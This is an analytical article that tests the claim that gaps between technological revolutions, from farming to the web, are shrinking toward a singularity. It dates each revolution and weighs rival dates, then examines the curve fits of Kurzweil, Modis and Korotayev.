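# The acceleration of technological revolutions, from agriculture to the internet, and its extrapolation to molecular nanotechnology and superintelligence

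## The argument and the terms it uses

A technological revolution is a new technology, or a group of technologies, that changes how most people live or produce. Standard examples include farming and the internet. Fuller lists add the Renaissance (mostly for the printing press), industry, electricity, nuclear power, computers and biotechnology. People who put these revolutions on a timeline have often noticed that the gaps between their starting dates seem to shrink, from thousands of years between farming and printing to decades between the computer and the internet. Some conclude that another revolution is close. They most often name molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way of building things atom by atom, and superintelligence, a machine far better than people at nearly all intellectual work.

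Authors disagree on how large the change has to be and whether it has to be fast. The definition on LessWrong, an online forum, requires a dramatic social change that happens "relatively quickly", and gives farming as its first example. *Nanotechnology*, a primer for policymakers by J. Storrs Hall (2024), also counts farming as a revolution, but a slow one. Farming is an odd example if a revolution has to be fast, but if it can be slow, writing, metalworking and cities also have a fair claim to be included.

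### Four claims

Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. History contains a definite series of technological revolutions, with dates that people could agree on.
2. The gaps between successive revolutions have shrunk.
3. Whatever caused the shrinking still operates.
4. The next revolution is therefore near, and it is possible to say what it will be.

Any of these can be wrong even if the others are right. Suppose the list is sound and the gaps shrank until about 1950. If they shrank because a growing number of people had time to invent things, they may stop shrinking once that number stops growing. Or suppose the acceleration is real and continues today, but in something that grows smoothly, such as the size of the world economy. Then dividing the process into eight revolutions rather than five or twenty is somewhat arbitrary, and the gaps mostly reflect the choices of whoever drew up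 the list.

The fourth claim combines two predictions that need different evidence: that the next revolution is near, and that it will be nanotechnology or superintelligence. The gaps between past revolutions might help estimate when the next one will come, but not what it will be. Someone in 1440 with a perfect list of every revolution since farming could not have worked out from it that the next would be printing. Predicting nanotechnology or superintelligence therefore requires evidence about the technologies themselves as well as about history.

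Nick Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, observed that people who expect an extremely rapid technological transition usually also expect it within a few decades, but that these beliefs are logically distinct. A transition could be very sudden and still be five hundred years away.

Because the argument needs all four claims, moderate doubts about each add up to a large doubt about the whole. For example, if someone gave the first claim an 80% chance, and each later claim an 80% chance if the earlier ones hold, the chance of all four being true would be about 41%. This weakens the argument but leaves its conclusion open, since a revolution might be close for reasons unrelated to the spacing of earlier ones. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), a mathematical paper on runaway growth in AI, describes one possible reason, which is that AI systems could enlarge the effective research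 workforce, which would then produce better AI systems.

### The two proposed successors

Molecular nanotechnology is the proposed manufacture of large products by machines that place atoms or small molecules one at a time. Hall prefers the name "atomically precise manufacturing" because the US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative and many researchers use "nanotechnology" for almost any work on matter below a few hundred nanometres, whether or not each atom ends up where a designer intended. His definition also requires that the machinery be able to make all its own parts, so that one factory could build another.

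A superintelligence is a system that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Bostrom includes strategic thinking, scientific analysis and technological creativity among those tasks, so a program that only plays chess does not qualify. Technological creativity matters most here because a system better than people at inventing could produce later inventions sooner, including better superintelligences.

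### Exponential growth, hyperbolic growth and the singularity date

Much of the confusion about accelerating history comes from running together two kinds of growth.

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate. The doubling time, which is how long the quantity takes to double, is therefore also constant. A quantity that doubles every 20 years grows by about 3.5% a year, whatever its size.

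In hyperbolic growth, a quantity's percentage growth rate rises as the quantity does. In the simplest case, doubling the quantity doubles its growth rate, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 20 years, the next takes 10, then 5, then 2.5, and so on. These times add up to 40 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into that period. ThatsMaths' *A Simple Growth Function* (2013) describes world population growth in the second millennium as hyperbolic.

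| Size of the quantity | Year reached, exponential | Year reached, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 40 | 30 |
| 8 | 60 | 35 |
| 16 | 80 | 37.5 |
| 1,024 | 200 | 39.96 |

The exponential column is calculated as $2^{t/20}$ and the hyperbolic column as $40/(40-t)$, where $t$ is the number of years since the start. The hyperbolic growth rate is $1/(40-t)$, or 2.5% a year at the start, 5% in year 20 and 10% in year 30. The two curves are hard to tell apart by eye for the first 20 years.

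The hyperbolic formula divides by zero at year 40. That year is its singularity date, the date at which a fitted curve reaches infinity or the gaps in a series shrink to zero. The date is a property of the formula and does not describe an event. The quantity is about a thousand times its starting size two weeks before year 40, and about a million times its starting size twenty minutes before. No population or economy can double within minutes, so the formula must stop holding before year 40, but it can't be used to predict when that happens or what comes after.

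The best-known singularity date is Friday, 13 November 2026. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Mora and Amiot, calculated it in 1960 by fitting a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population. The curve becomes infinite on that date. *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, published a month before the date, notes that the population is still finite. A fit made after von Foerster's, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, used economic output as well as population and put the date at 2052, give or take ten years. That paper treats the date as marking a transition, which may already have begun, to qualitatively new behaviour, and does not predict an infinite population.

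Most people who use the word "singularity" about technology are similarly careful. Bostrom uses it to mean extreme abruptness and disclaims any literal infinity. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) calls endless acceleration an idealization that stands for a critical threshold, comparable to a phase transition in physics. The objection that nothing real becomes infinite is correct, but these authors don't claim otherwise. A better objection is that without a literal infinity, the exact date loses most of its meaning.

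*Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years* (2015) points out that a single doubling time can characterise only exponential growth. For any other kind of growth, one has to show how the doubling time changes. Saying that the world economy doubles every 25 years therefore assumes exponential growth, at least over the period in question.

Shrinking gaps between revolutions need not lead to a singularity date. If each gap is half the last, as in 100, 50, 25 and 12.5 years, the gaps add up to at most 200 years, so the series has a singularity date. If the gaps are instead 100 years divided by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on, giving roughly 100, 50, 33, 25 and 20 years, they also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so there is no singularity date. The first two gaps are the same in both series, and the third differs by only eight years, which is less than historians'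 disagreement over when the Industrial Revolution began.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) states as a theorem that a quantity growing in steps reaches a singularity if and only if the times between steps add up to a finite total while the gains add up to infinity. If the times do not have a finite total, there is no singularity, however large the gain at each step. The claim that the gaps between technological revolutions have shrunk is therefore much weaker than the claim that they have shrunk fast enough to reach zero by a certain date. A forecast that the next gap will be short needs only the weaker claim and some reason to expect the trend to continue.

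### Where the argument appears

The idea dates from the mid-twentieth century. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann, a founder of computing, about how accelerating technology seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. The statistician I. J. Good linked the idea to machine intelligence in 1965, and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised it in 1993.

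In *Nanoethics and Technological Revolutions* (2006), a précis of a few pages, the philosopher Bostrom gives a short list of technological revolutions. It begins with farming, some eleven thousand years ago, followed by Gutenberg's movable type, which he dates to 1448. Next are the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957, which prompted the United States to set up the research agency whose network later became the internet. Bostrom then turns to nanotechnology. The gaps between the four earlier events are more than ten thousand years, about five hundred years, and less than two decades.

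Bostrom asks an ethical question: how would people's moral principles and impact assessments have fared if they had applied them at the start of an earlier revolution? Gutenberg's press produced Bibles and helped bring about the Reformation and mass literacy, and a few hundred years later an improved version of it produced *Mein Kampf*. Bostrom suggests that such comparisons might make people more modest about predicting the long-term consequences of what they are about to do. He treats nanotechnology as a possible revolution. In a longer companion essay, *Technological revolutions: Ethics and policy in the dark*, Bostrom (2007) again stresses how unpredictable the long-term impacts are. His modesty concerns the consequences of a technology that people can already imagine, which is a different problem from guessing the date of the next one. In the précis, he doesn't calculate the gaps between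 revolutions, say that they are shrinking, or make a forecast. The précis supplies material for the first two claims of the four-part argument but doesn't address the others, so it would be a mistake to cite it as an instance of that argument.

Hall's primer comes much closer to making the argument. It opens with farming, the printing press and computers, describes "a clear pattern" in which technological revolutions "have been coming faster", and concludes from this that there is good reason to expect another one soon. The rest of the primer presents atomically precise manufacturing as that revolution.

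Hall's opening confuses how quickly revolutions take effect with how often they arrive. His evidence is that farming changed life slowly, printing over a few centuries, and computers within a few decades. But revolutions could arrive at a constant rate even if each new technology spread faster than the last. Hall gives no formula or date. He chooses nanotechnology for an engineering reason, based on what machines that copy themselves could produce, and that reason doesn't depend on the history. He also says that nuclear power, a familiar entry in lists of revolutions, disappointed, changing the average person's life far less than the family car did.

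The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil made the strongest version of the argument. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) predicted that before the middle of this century technology would grow so steeply that the curve would look vertical. He calls this period the Singularity and expects it to transform human life irreversibly, as people merge with their machines. His main measure is the rate of "paradigm shift", the rate at which people replace one basic technical approach with another, which he said doubles every ten years. At that rate, the whole twentieth century produced about twenty years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. The next twenty years' worth would take fourteen years, and the twenty after that would take seven.

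A rate that doubles every ten years grows exponentially, so it has no singularity date in the mathematical sense. Kurzweil illustrates the word "singularity" with the curve $1/x$, which goes to infinity as $x$ approaches zero, but he writes that real growth rates will remain finite, though so extreme that they look like a rupture to people without enhanced minds. His date, "before the middle of this century", is therefore a judgement about when change becomes too fast to follow, and someone using the same curve with a different threshold would name another decade.

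Kurzweil also gives a reason to expect the acceleration to continue, described in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a critical history of such predictions. He grants that any single technology grows exponentially for a while and then levels off, but he extrapolates the succession of technologies, in which each new one builds on those before it. His forecast can therefore hold even if computer chips stop improving, provided that another technology takes over in time. This condition is hard to test in advance, because whenever a technology levels off, a believer can say that its successor is on the way.

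Kurzweil supports the claim with charts of milestones that begin with the origin of life, so his list is far longer than Bostrom's or Hall's. Farming, printing and some form of computing appear on all three lists. Bostrom's omits the Industrial Revolution, and only Hall's treats the car as a separate age.

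## The eight revolutions and the gaps between them

Measuring the gaps between revolutions requires a date for each, but none of the eight on the fuller list began on a single day. Authors usually treat one event, such as the opening of a factory or a successful experiment, as the start. Most of the revolutions have several possible starting events, sometimes centuries apart.

### Farming

Farming allowed people to stay in one place, store food and eventually support towns full of people who didn't farm. It is usually said to have begun in the Near East around 9000 BCE, a date that fits the archaeology reasonably well. Larson, Piperno and colleagues (2014), in *Current perspectives and the future of domestication studies*, place the first domestication of plants and animals for food between 12,000 and 11,000 years ago, as the last ice age ended.

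Larson and colleagues count at least eleven regions where people began farming independently, mostly in two periods, from about 12,000 to 9,000 years ago and from 7,000 to 4,000 years ago. In Mexico, people domesticated maize from a wild grass about 9,000 years ago, according to *Advances in Genomics Approaches Shed Light on Crop Domestication*. In northern China, two kinds of millet had begun adapting to cultivation by 6,500 years ago, and rice followed in central China about 500 years later, according to Gillis, Dal Corso and colleagues in *Unravelling domestication* (2025).

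Each of these beginnings was also slow. Wild cereals scatter their seeds when ripe, while domesticated ones keep them until harvest. Larson and colleagues report that the domesticated trait took some 2,000 to 4,000 years to become fixed in wheat, barley and rice, so for many centuries people cultivated plants that were still wild. Other crops may have changed faster. One species of squash had lost its bitterness within 800 years of the first evidence for its domestication. *Commensal domestication pathways amongst plants* recommends thinking of domestication as an episode rather than a point in time, which makes sense for archaeology but makes the gaps between revolutions harder to measure.

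The earliest rival date for the start of farming comes from Ohalo II, a camp beside the Sea of Galilee where hunter-gatherers lived about 23,000 years ago. *The Origin of Cultivation and Proto-Weeds, Long Before Neolithic Farming* (Snir, Nadel and colleagues, 2015) reports that about 150,000 seeds and fruits from the site included wild wheat, barley and oats, mixed with thirteen species that are now common weeds. Of 320 fragments of barley stalk, 36% had the rough scars typical of domesticated plants, far more than wild stands normally produce. The inhabitants also had flint sickle blades. Snir and colleagues conclude that these people planted small trial plots, but they don't claim that the cereals were domesticated, and they found no sign that anyone continued the practice. That makes the site a weak candidate for the start of the agricultural revolution, though accepting it would more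 than double the gap between farming and printing.

Dates of wide use are later than the conventional starting dates. *Tendencies in the Tempo of Prehistoric Agricultural Expansions* (Fort, 2025), a worldwide review, found that farming mostly spread inland at about one kilometre a year. Cereal farming reached Britain and Ireland around 4000 BCE, about five thousand years after the conventional start of agriculture.

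Farming's effect on population is hard to see in the long-run figures. Bostrom writes in *Nanoethics and Technological Revolutions* that population "exploded" after people took up farming, even as nutrition got worse, but Our World in Data's *How has world population growth changed over time?* (2023) gives an average growth rate of only 0.04% a year from 10,000 BCE, when world population was about 4 million, until 1700.

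Forager populations may have grown as fast as those adopting farming. In *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, Zahid, Robinson and Kelly inferred population growth from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period, since more people leave more charcoal and bone. They corrected for older remains being less likely to survive. From 7,900 dates in Wyoming and Colorado, they estimated that the forager population there grew by 0.041% a year between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, doubling about every 1,700 years. European societies that were adopting farming grew at about the same rate.

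Evidence from skeletons points the other way. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* describes a comparison of 200 cemeteries which suggests that births per woman in the Levant rose from 4.5 to 10 after the change to farming. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* describes similar evidence from the share of young people among the dead, but warns that cemetery samples are small and often lack the youngest children. Cemeteries also can't show how fast a population grew unless one knows how many people died at each age. In the model used by Zahid and colleagues, 4.11 births per woman produce growth of 0.04% a year, and 4.15 produce twice that. If births in the Levant did more than double, deaths must have risen almost as much, or the region would have filled up very quickly.

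*Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans* describes a theory that proposes roughly this. In this account, early farming populations first grew by 1–2% a year because of a starchy diet and a settled life. Then new diseases, poorer nutrition and dirtier living conditions raised the death rate until growth stopped. At 1–2% a year, a population doubles every 35 to 70 years, so the burst of growth could have ended within a few centuries.

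Radiocarbon counts would probably miss such a burst. In *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020) simulated populations that repeatedly boomed and crashed, and found that 5,000 artificial dates drawn from them showed only the long-term average. Recent foragers often grow by 1–2% a year. At that rate, a hundred people would become billions within about two thousand years, so earlier foragers must have suffered repeated crashes. Tallavaara and Jørgensen argue that the slow long-term rise among foragers reflects how much food the environment supplied. The matching rates in America and Europe could therefore have different causes, since a warming climate could have given foragers more food while crops did the same for farmers.

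Farming belongs on the list because of what it eventually made possible, but it is unclear whether anyone alive in 9000 BCE, or even 7000 BCE, would have noticed a revolution.

### Printing and the Renaissance

A press with movable type allowed a workshop to make hundreds of identical copies of a book in the time a scribe needed for a few. The usual date for the press is 1448, when Johannes Gutenberg was back in Mainz borrowing money, probably to build it. Some historians prefer about 1455, when he finished his Bible, but the seven-year difference hardly changes the gaps between revolutions.

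Printing began much earlier in East Asia. By 868, Chinese printers were carving whole pages into wooden blocks to make the Diamond Sutra, the oldest surviving printed book that bears a date. Bi Sheng made movable type from baked clay in the 1040s, and Korean printers used metal type for a Buddhist text in 1377, some seventy years before Gutenberg. Gutenberg's work in Mainz therefore began the mass production of books in Europe. A worldwide list could reasonably date printing from 868, which would lengthen the gap to the Industrial Revolution from 323 years to about 900.

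Calling this entry "the Renaissance", as some lists do, is also misleading, because the press can't have started a movement that was already a century old. The Renaissance was well under way in Italy in the fourteenth century, and Petrarch, often called its first great scholar, died in 1374. Bostrom calls the press a major factor fuelling the Renaissance, and it certainly spread the work of Renaissance scholars.

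By 1500, European printers had produced between 10 and 20 million books, more than all the scribes of the fifteenth century. The economic effects are harder to find. The economist Jeremiah Dittmar found that European cities that adopted the press in the fifteenth century grew about 60% faster over the next hundred years than similar cities without one, yet historical estimates of income per person show no jump. World population took nearly seven centuries to double to half a billion, a level it reached in the mid-sixteenth century according to Our World in Data, and most of that growth came before Gutenberg.

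### Industry

The Industrial Revolution replaced muscle and hand tools with machinery powered first by water and later by coal. The date 1771 refers to Richard Arkwright's cotton mill at Cromford in Derbyshire, which brought spinning machines and hundreds of workers together under one roof. Water drove the mill, so the date marks the arrival of the factory, not the steam engine. Thomas Newcomen had built a working steam engine by 1712 to pump water out of mines, and James Watt patented his more efficient design in 1769. Scientific American's *Not So Revolutionary* describes the first Industrial Revolution as lasting from the 1770s to the 1860s.

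Growth was slow at first. Economic historians once thought that British output grew by about 3% a year in the early nineteenth century. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley revised the figures down to about 0.6% a year for 1760–1780, 1.4% for 1780–1801 and 1.9% for 1801–1831. The population was also growing by 1% a year or more after 1780, so output per person rose by only about half a percent a year. In 1800, British water wheels still supplied more than three times as much power as steam engines, and steam caught up only around 1830. An observer could not have dated the revolution by its effects until at least sixty years after Cromford.

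World population figures make the date look even less sharp. Our World in Data's *Population Growth* gives 595 million people in 1700, 983 million in 1800 and 1.6 billion in 1900, which means population grew about 0.5% a year in both centuries. That is roughly twelve times the average rate of the previous eleven thousand years, and most of the eighteenth-century growth was in countries without factories. Estimates for 1700 are rough, and population isn't the best measure of industry, but population growth had clearly sped up before machines could have caused it.

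The inventions of the Industrial Revolution and the late nineteenth century eventually raised farm productivity so much that farming stopped being the main occupation in industrial countries, as Scientific American points out. Judged by its effect on what most people do for a living, the Industrial Revolution belongs on the list more clearly than any other revolution since agriculture.

### Electricity

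Electricity let people produce power in one place and use it in another, in amounts small enough for a lamp or large enough for a steelworks. In 1882 Thomas Edison's companies opened central power stations at Holborn Viaduct in London and Pearl Street in New York. The New York station initially lit about 400 lamps.

Michael Faraday discovered how to generate a current with a moving magnet in 1831, and telegraph companies were selling an electrical service by the 1840s. Scientific American includes the light bulb in a second industrial revolution from the 1870s to the 1910s, along with the telephone, the internal-combustion engine and the germ theory of disease. This grouping has merit, since it is odd to give electricity its own entry but leave out engines, which transformed transport and farming, and germ theory, which probably saved more lives than electric light. Fourmilab, a personal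 website with its own list of industrial revolutions, adds mass production at 1908, with a note that it is harder to date. Ford didn't start its moving assembly line until 1913.

Electric motors supplied about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and more than half by 1919. About half of American homes had electricity by 1925. The delay between the building of power stations and the rise in productivity later became a standard example in debates about computers.

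### Nuclear power

The atomic bomb and the nuclear reactor both split atomic nuclei, which releases about a million times more energy per kilogram than burning coal. The nuclear revolution is usually dated to 1945, when the United States tested a bomb in New Mexico in July and destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. Enrico Fermi's team had started the first reactor, in Chicago, in December 1942. The first nuclear station to supply a public grid opened at Obninsk, near Moscow, in 1954.

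Nuclear power's place on the list is doubtful. A technological revolution is supposed to change how most people live or produce, and nuclear power has not done that. Reactors supplied about 17% of the world's electricity at their peak in the mid-1990s and supply about 9% now. Their share of all the energy people use is only 4 or 5%, depending on how one converts between heat and electricity. If every reactor had been a coal plant instead, the air would be dirtier and the climate warmer, but most people would live and work much as they do.

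LessWrong's *Technological revolution* lists the bomb but not reactors, and the bomb has the better case for being called a revolution. Nuclear weapons changed how governments plan for war, and they may be why the great powers haven't fought each other directly on a large scale since 1945. If so, they have affected billions of people. But no one can count wars that didn't happen, and preventing wars is a different kind of effect from those that put farming and industry on the list.

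### Computers

An electronic computer can carry out any calculation that someone can write as a series of steps, thousands of times faster than a person. The date 1945–46 refers to ENIAC, a machine built at the University of Pennsylvania for the US Army. It could do about 5,000 additions a second. Its first large job, in late 1945, was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb, and its builders showed it to the public in February 1946.

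Konrad Zuse's Z3, a programmable machine made of telephone relays, was running in Berlin in 1941. British codebreakers were using the electronic Colossus by early 1944, though the government kept it secret for decades. ENIAC's operators at first had to rewire it for each new problem. In 1948, a small prototype in Manchester became the first electronic machine to run a program from its own memory, as nearly all computers now do. Those who care more about cheap computing than about the first computer may date the revolution to 1971, when Intel put a whole processor on a commercial chip.

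Only 8% of American households had a computer in 1984, and the share passed half in 2000. Businesses and governments used computers much earlier, for payrolls, censuses and airline bookings, so household figures understate the technology's early effect.

### Biotechnology

Brewers and farmers have used living things as technology for thousands of years. James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA in 1953, and Paul Berg joined DNA from two viruses in a test tube in 1972. In 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues in California showed that they could cut a gene out of one organism, insert it into a bacterium and have the bacterium copy it.

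The first medicine made this way was human insulin, which American regulators approved in 1982. Before that, people with diabetes injected insulin from the pancreases of pigs and cattle. Farmers planted genetically modified crops on about 190 million hectares in 2019, roughly an eighth of the world's cropland. Many COVID-19 vaccines also depended on genetic engineering, and billions of people received at least one dose.

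These are real achievements, but there is no visible change at 1973 on a graph of world population, output or energy. People call biotechnology a revolution partly because of what they expect from it. It therefore fits awkwardly in a historical series, because a list that includes promising recent technologies will always have many entries near the present.

### The internet

The internet made it cheap to send any kind of information to anyone with a connection. The date 1991 refers to the year Tim Berners-Lee, at the physics laboratory CERN near Geneva, announced the World Wide Web to the public. The web is a system of linked pages that runs on the internet, which is older. ARPANET, the American research network that grew into the internet, carried its first message in October 1969 and switched to the present internet's basic communication rules in January 1983.

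Fewer than 1% of the world's people were online in 1995, about half were by 2018, and roughly three-quarters were by 2025. No earlier revolution on the list reached so many people so soon after its listed start date, partly because the date used for the internet is late. Counting from ARPANET, the internet took almost fifty years to reach half the world.

### The table of gaps

| Revolution | Event that sets the date | Date | Years since the previous entry | Some rival dates |
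|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | Cultivation in the Near East | about 9000 BCE | – | about 21,000 BCE; 4000 BCE in Britain |
| Printing | Gutenberg's movable type | 1448 | about 10,450 | 868; 1040s |
| Industry | Arkwright's mill at Cromford | 1771 | 323 | 1712; about 1830 |
| Electricity | First central power stations | 1882 | 111 | 1831; 1870s |
| Nuclear power and computers | Atomic bomb and ENIAC | 1945 | 63 | 1942 or 1954; 1941, 1948 or 1971 |
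| Biotechnology | Recombinant DNA | 1973 | 28 | 1953; 1982 |
| Internet | Public web | 1991 | 18 | 1969; 1983 |

Each gap is shorter than the one before it, but most of the shrinking happens between the first gap and the second. The first gap, from farming to printing, lasts about 10,450 years and takes up about 95% of the whole period. It is 32 times as long as the second gap, while each later gap is between 1.6 and 2.9 times as long as the next. The last gap is 18 years. The first step accounts for 97% of the total fall measured in years, and more than half of it measured in proportions.

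That first step doesn't depend on exact dates, since the gap between farming and printing would be nearly five thousand years even if farming began in 4000 BCE and printing in 868. But it does depend on counting no revolutions between the first farms and the first books, a period that includes writing, cities and iron. The remaining gaps total 543 years, much less than the uncertainty over when farming began.

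The later gaps shrink steadily only because the table treats the bomb and the computer as one entry. Listing them separately, with the bomb in 1945 and ENIAC in 1946, makes the last four gaps 63, 1, 27 and 18 years. Dating the computer from the microprocessor instead of ENIAC makes them 63, 26, 2 and 18 years.

There is a case for merging nuclear power and the computer into one revolution, because spending on the same war funded both and neither depended much on the other's success. But merging whatever falls close together is a bad rule for testing whether history is accelerating. If revolutions were arriving at ever shorter intervals, the rule would eventually merge them all and hide the acceleration. Merging also makes the doubts about nuclear power irrelevant to the arithmetic, because without nuclear power the computer would still mark a revolution at 1945 and every gap would stay the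 same.

Even with the merged entry, whether the gaps keep shrinking after 1945 depends on how the next two revolutions are dated. Biotechnology could start in 1953, 1973 or 1982, and the internet in 1969, 1983 or 1991, which makes nine combinations. The gaps keep shrinking in six of them, but not in the three that start biotechnology with the double helix in 1953. Two gaps of different lengths put in random order would shrink half the time, so six out of nine is very weak evidence of acceleration. If the bomb and the computer count separately, the gaps don't keep shrinking in any of the nine combinations.

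Dating the internet to ARPANET in 1969 puts it before biotechnology in 1973. The last three gaps are then 63, 24 and 4 years, so they shrink even faster than in the table. But the list then ends in 1973, and 53 years had passed by 2026 without another entry. If the internet is dated to the web in 1991 instead, the gap since the last entry is 35 years, already longer than either of the two gaps before it. Anyone who thinks the gaps are still shrinking needs to add a revolution after 1991, and smartphones or recent AI systems are the obvious candidates.

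### Invention or wide use

All of these dates except the one for farming mark inventions or first uses. Dates of wide use seem closer to what "revolution" means, because a technology changes how most people live only when most people have it. But they are harder to choose, because they depend on how many users count as wide use.

Suppose we date a revolution from when it reached about half the people in a leading country. Printing might then date from the 1750s, when about half of English brides and grooms could sign their names, and industry from 1851, when the census found that most people in England and Wales lived in towns. About half of American homes had electricity by 1925, a computer by 2000 and an internet connection by 2001. The gaps between these dates are roughly 95, 75, 75 and 1 years. Nuclear power has no date because only a few countries, such as France, have ever got half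 their electricity from it, and it's hard to say what reaching half the people would mean for biotechnology.

These measures are crude and don't match one another well. Being able to sign one's name is different from owning printed books, and living in a town is different from working in a factory. Still, the gaps no longer shrink steadily. The first three are fairly similar, and then the computer and the internet reached American homes almost together because people bought computers to use the internet.

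The delay between invention and wide use fell from about 300 years for printing to 80 for industry and 43 for electricity, rose to 55 for computers, then fell to 10 for the web. This supports Hall's observation that revolutions have taken effect more quickly over time, but it does not show whether they arrive more often.

### From eleven regions to one laboratory

The entries also become narrower in scope toward the present. People on several continents developed farming independently over thousands of years, but every later entry is dated by a Western invention. The date for printing comes from one workshop in Mainz, although printers in China and Korea had been at work for centuries. The dates after that come from Britain, the United States or, for the web, CERN, on the Franco-Swiss border.

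This affects the gaps as well as the fairness of the list. If the compiler divided farming as finely as the twentieth century, each independent beginning could have its own entry, and so could the plough, irrigation and the domestication of the horse. The early part of the series would be crowded and irregular. If the compiler instead grouped the last 250 years as broadly as farming, then factories, power stations, computers and the web might all be stages of one long industrial revolution that started in Britain and hasn't finished spreading. The table would have three entries and two gaps, one of about 10,450 years and one of 323.

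## How shrinking gaps are turned into a date

To predict a date from the gaps, a forecaster needs a rule for how they will keep shrinking. The simplest rule is that each gap is a fixed fraction of the one before it.

### Adding up the remaining gaps

Call this fraction $r$, a number between 0 and 1, and suppose the last gap was $d$ years long. The next gap will be $rd$ years, the one after that $r^2d$, and so on without end. The total is

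$$S = rd + r^2d + r^3d + \dots$$

Multiplying by $r$ gives the same series without its first term, so $S - rS = rd$. It follows that

$$S = d \times \frac{r}{1-r}$$

The infinitely many remaining revolutions all fit into the $S$ years after the last entry on the list, and the singularity date is the end of that period. If each gap is half the previous one, $S$ equals $d$, the length of the last gap on the list. If each gap is 0.9 times the previous one, $S$ equals $9d$.

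After the enormous first gap, between farming and printing, the gaps in the table of revolutions are 323, 111, 63, 28 and 18 years, ending with the web in 1991. The ratios between successive gaps are 0.34, 0.57, 0.44 and 0.64. Their geometric average, the constant ratio that would turn 323 years into 18 in four steps, is about 0.49. At that ratio, the remaining gaps add up to 17 years, which puts the limit near 2008. At the most recent ratio, 0.64, they add up to 32 years, which puts it near 2023. Including the first gap lowers the average to 0.28 and moves the limit to 1998.

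All of these dates have passed. The calculation is an illustration made for this report, but the published forecasts rest on much the same arithmetic. The problem remains if we consider only the next few revolutions and ignore the point at which their number becomes infinite. With the average ratio, revolutions on the scale of the internet should have begun in about 2000, 2004 and 2006.

The dates of recent revolutions are too uncertain for this method to support any particular forecast. If the internet dates from ARPANET, the last ratio puts the limit less than a year after the gene-splicing experiment of 1973. Changing one entry can move the answer by fifty years, so anyone who defends the method by citing this uncertainty must also give up its forecast.

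A better reply is that the list stops too early. Adding the smartphone, dated from the first iPhone in 2007, raises the average ratio to 0.55 and moves the limit to 2026. Also adding generative AI, dated from ChatGPT's release in 2022, moves the limit to 2044. Adding generative AI without the smartphone creates a 31-year gap, much longer than the one before it, and the average ratio then puts the limit at 2074.

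These additions keep the forecast from going out of date, but they are evidence against the rule behind it. If gaps shrank by a constant ratio, each new revolution would arrive when the rule predicts, and the limit would stay the same. Instead, each of the first two additions moves the limit about 18 years later.

### The same rule as a rate

Published versions of the argument usually work with the rate of events instead of the gaps. Let $T$ be the limit and $t$ the date of some event, so that $T-t$ is the time left. Under the constant-ratio rule, the next gap always takes up the same share of the time left, namely $1-r$. The rate of events is one divided by the gap:

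$$\text{rate} = \frac{1}{(1-r)(T-t)} = \frac{C}{T-t}, \qquad C = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

This hyperbola becomes infinite at $T$. If each gap is half the last, $C$ is 2. The next event is then 100 years away at 200 years before $T$, and 10 years away at 20 years before $T$.

Taking logarithms gives $\log(\text{gap}) = \log(T-t) - \log C$. The events therefore lie on a straight line with a slope of 1 on a chart of the gap against $T-t$ with logarithmic axes, where each step along either axis multiplies the value by ten. A rate that grew exponentially would curve on this chart, but it would be straight on one with a logarithmic axis for the rate and an ordinary axis for time.

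The straight line gives little information about the singularity date $T$. Moving $T$ from 2030 to 2100 changes the time left at the start of farming by less than 1%, and at earlier events by even less, but it nearly triples the time left in 1991. Almost all the information about $T$ therefore comes from the last few entries on a list, however far back the list goes.

### Billions of years of milestones

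Kurzweil drew several charts of this kind in *The Singularity Is Near*. One combines fifteen lists of key events, from sources such as the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and plots the time from each event to the next against how long ago the event happened. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points scatter around a straight line. Kurzweil didn't fit a curve to the points, and his best-known date for the Singularity, 2045, doesn't come from this chart.

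Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, points out that the acceleration in Kurzweil's charts is hyperbolic, not exponential as Kurzweil calls it, because it forms a straight line on two logarithmic axes. If the charts are right, the pattern has a true singularity date, which Kurzweil never calculated.

The data for one of the charts came from the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he pooled 302 dates from thirteen lists. One was Sagan's "cosmic calendar", which squeezes the history of the universe into a single year, and another came from the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer. Modis sorted the dates into clusters and took the peak of each as a milestone. The resulting 28 milestones run from the big bang to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, both dated to about 1995.

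Modis wanted to measure how much complexity each milestone added. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it added multiplied by the time until the next one, and assumed that all 28 were equally important. The complexity a milestone added is then inversely proportional to the gap after it. His complexity values therefore come entirely from the gaps between milestones, with no independent measurement of complexity.

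Modis then fitted two curves, using each milestone's number in the sequence instead of its date. The first was an exponential, which is equivalent to the constant-ratio rule, with each gap 47% as long as the one before. The gaps after 1995 would therefore be 13.4, 6.3 and 3.0 years, and so on. They add up to about 25 years, which puts the limit near 2020. He preferred the second curve, an S-curve with no singularity.

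Korotayev took the same milestones without the big bang, as Kurzweil had, and worked with dates. He converted each gap into a rate and searched for the value of $T$ that gave the best fit. The answer was 2029:

$$\text{milestones per year} = \frac{2.054}{(2029-t)^{1.003}}$$

The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is almost identical to the simple hyperbola. The curve accounts for 99.89% of the variation in the data (an R-squared of 0.9989).

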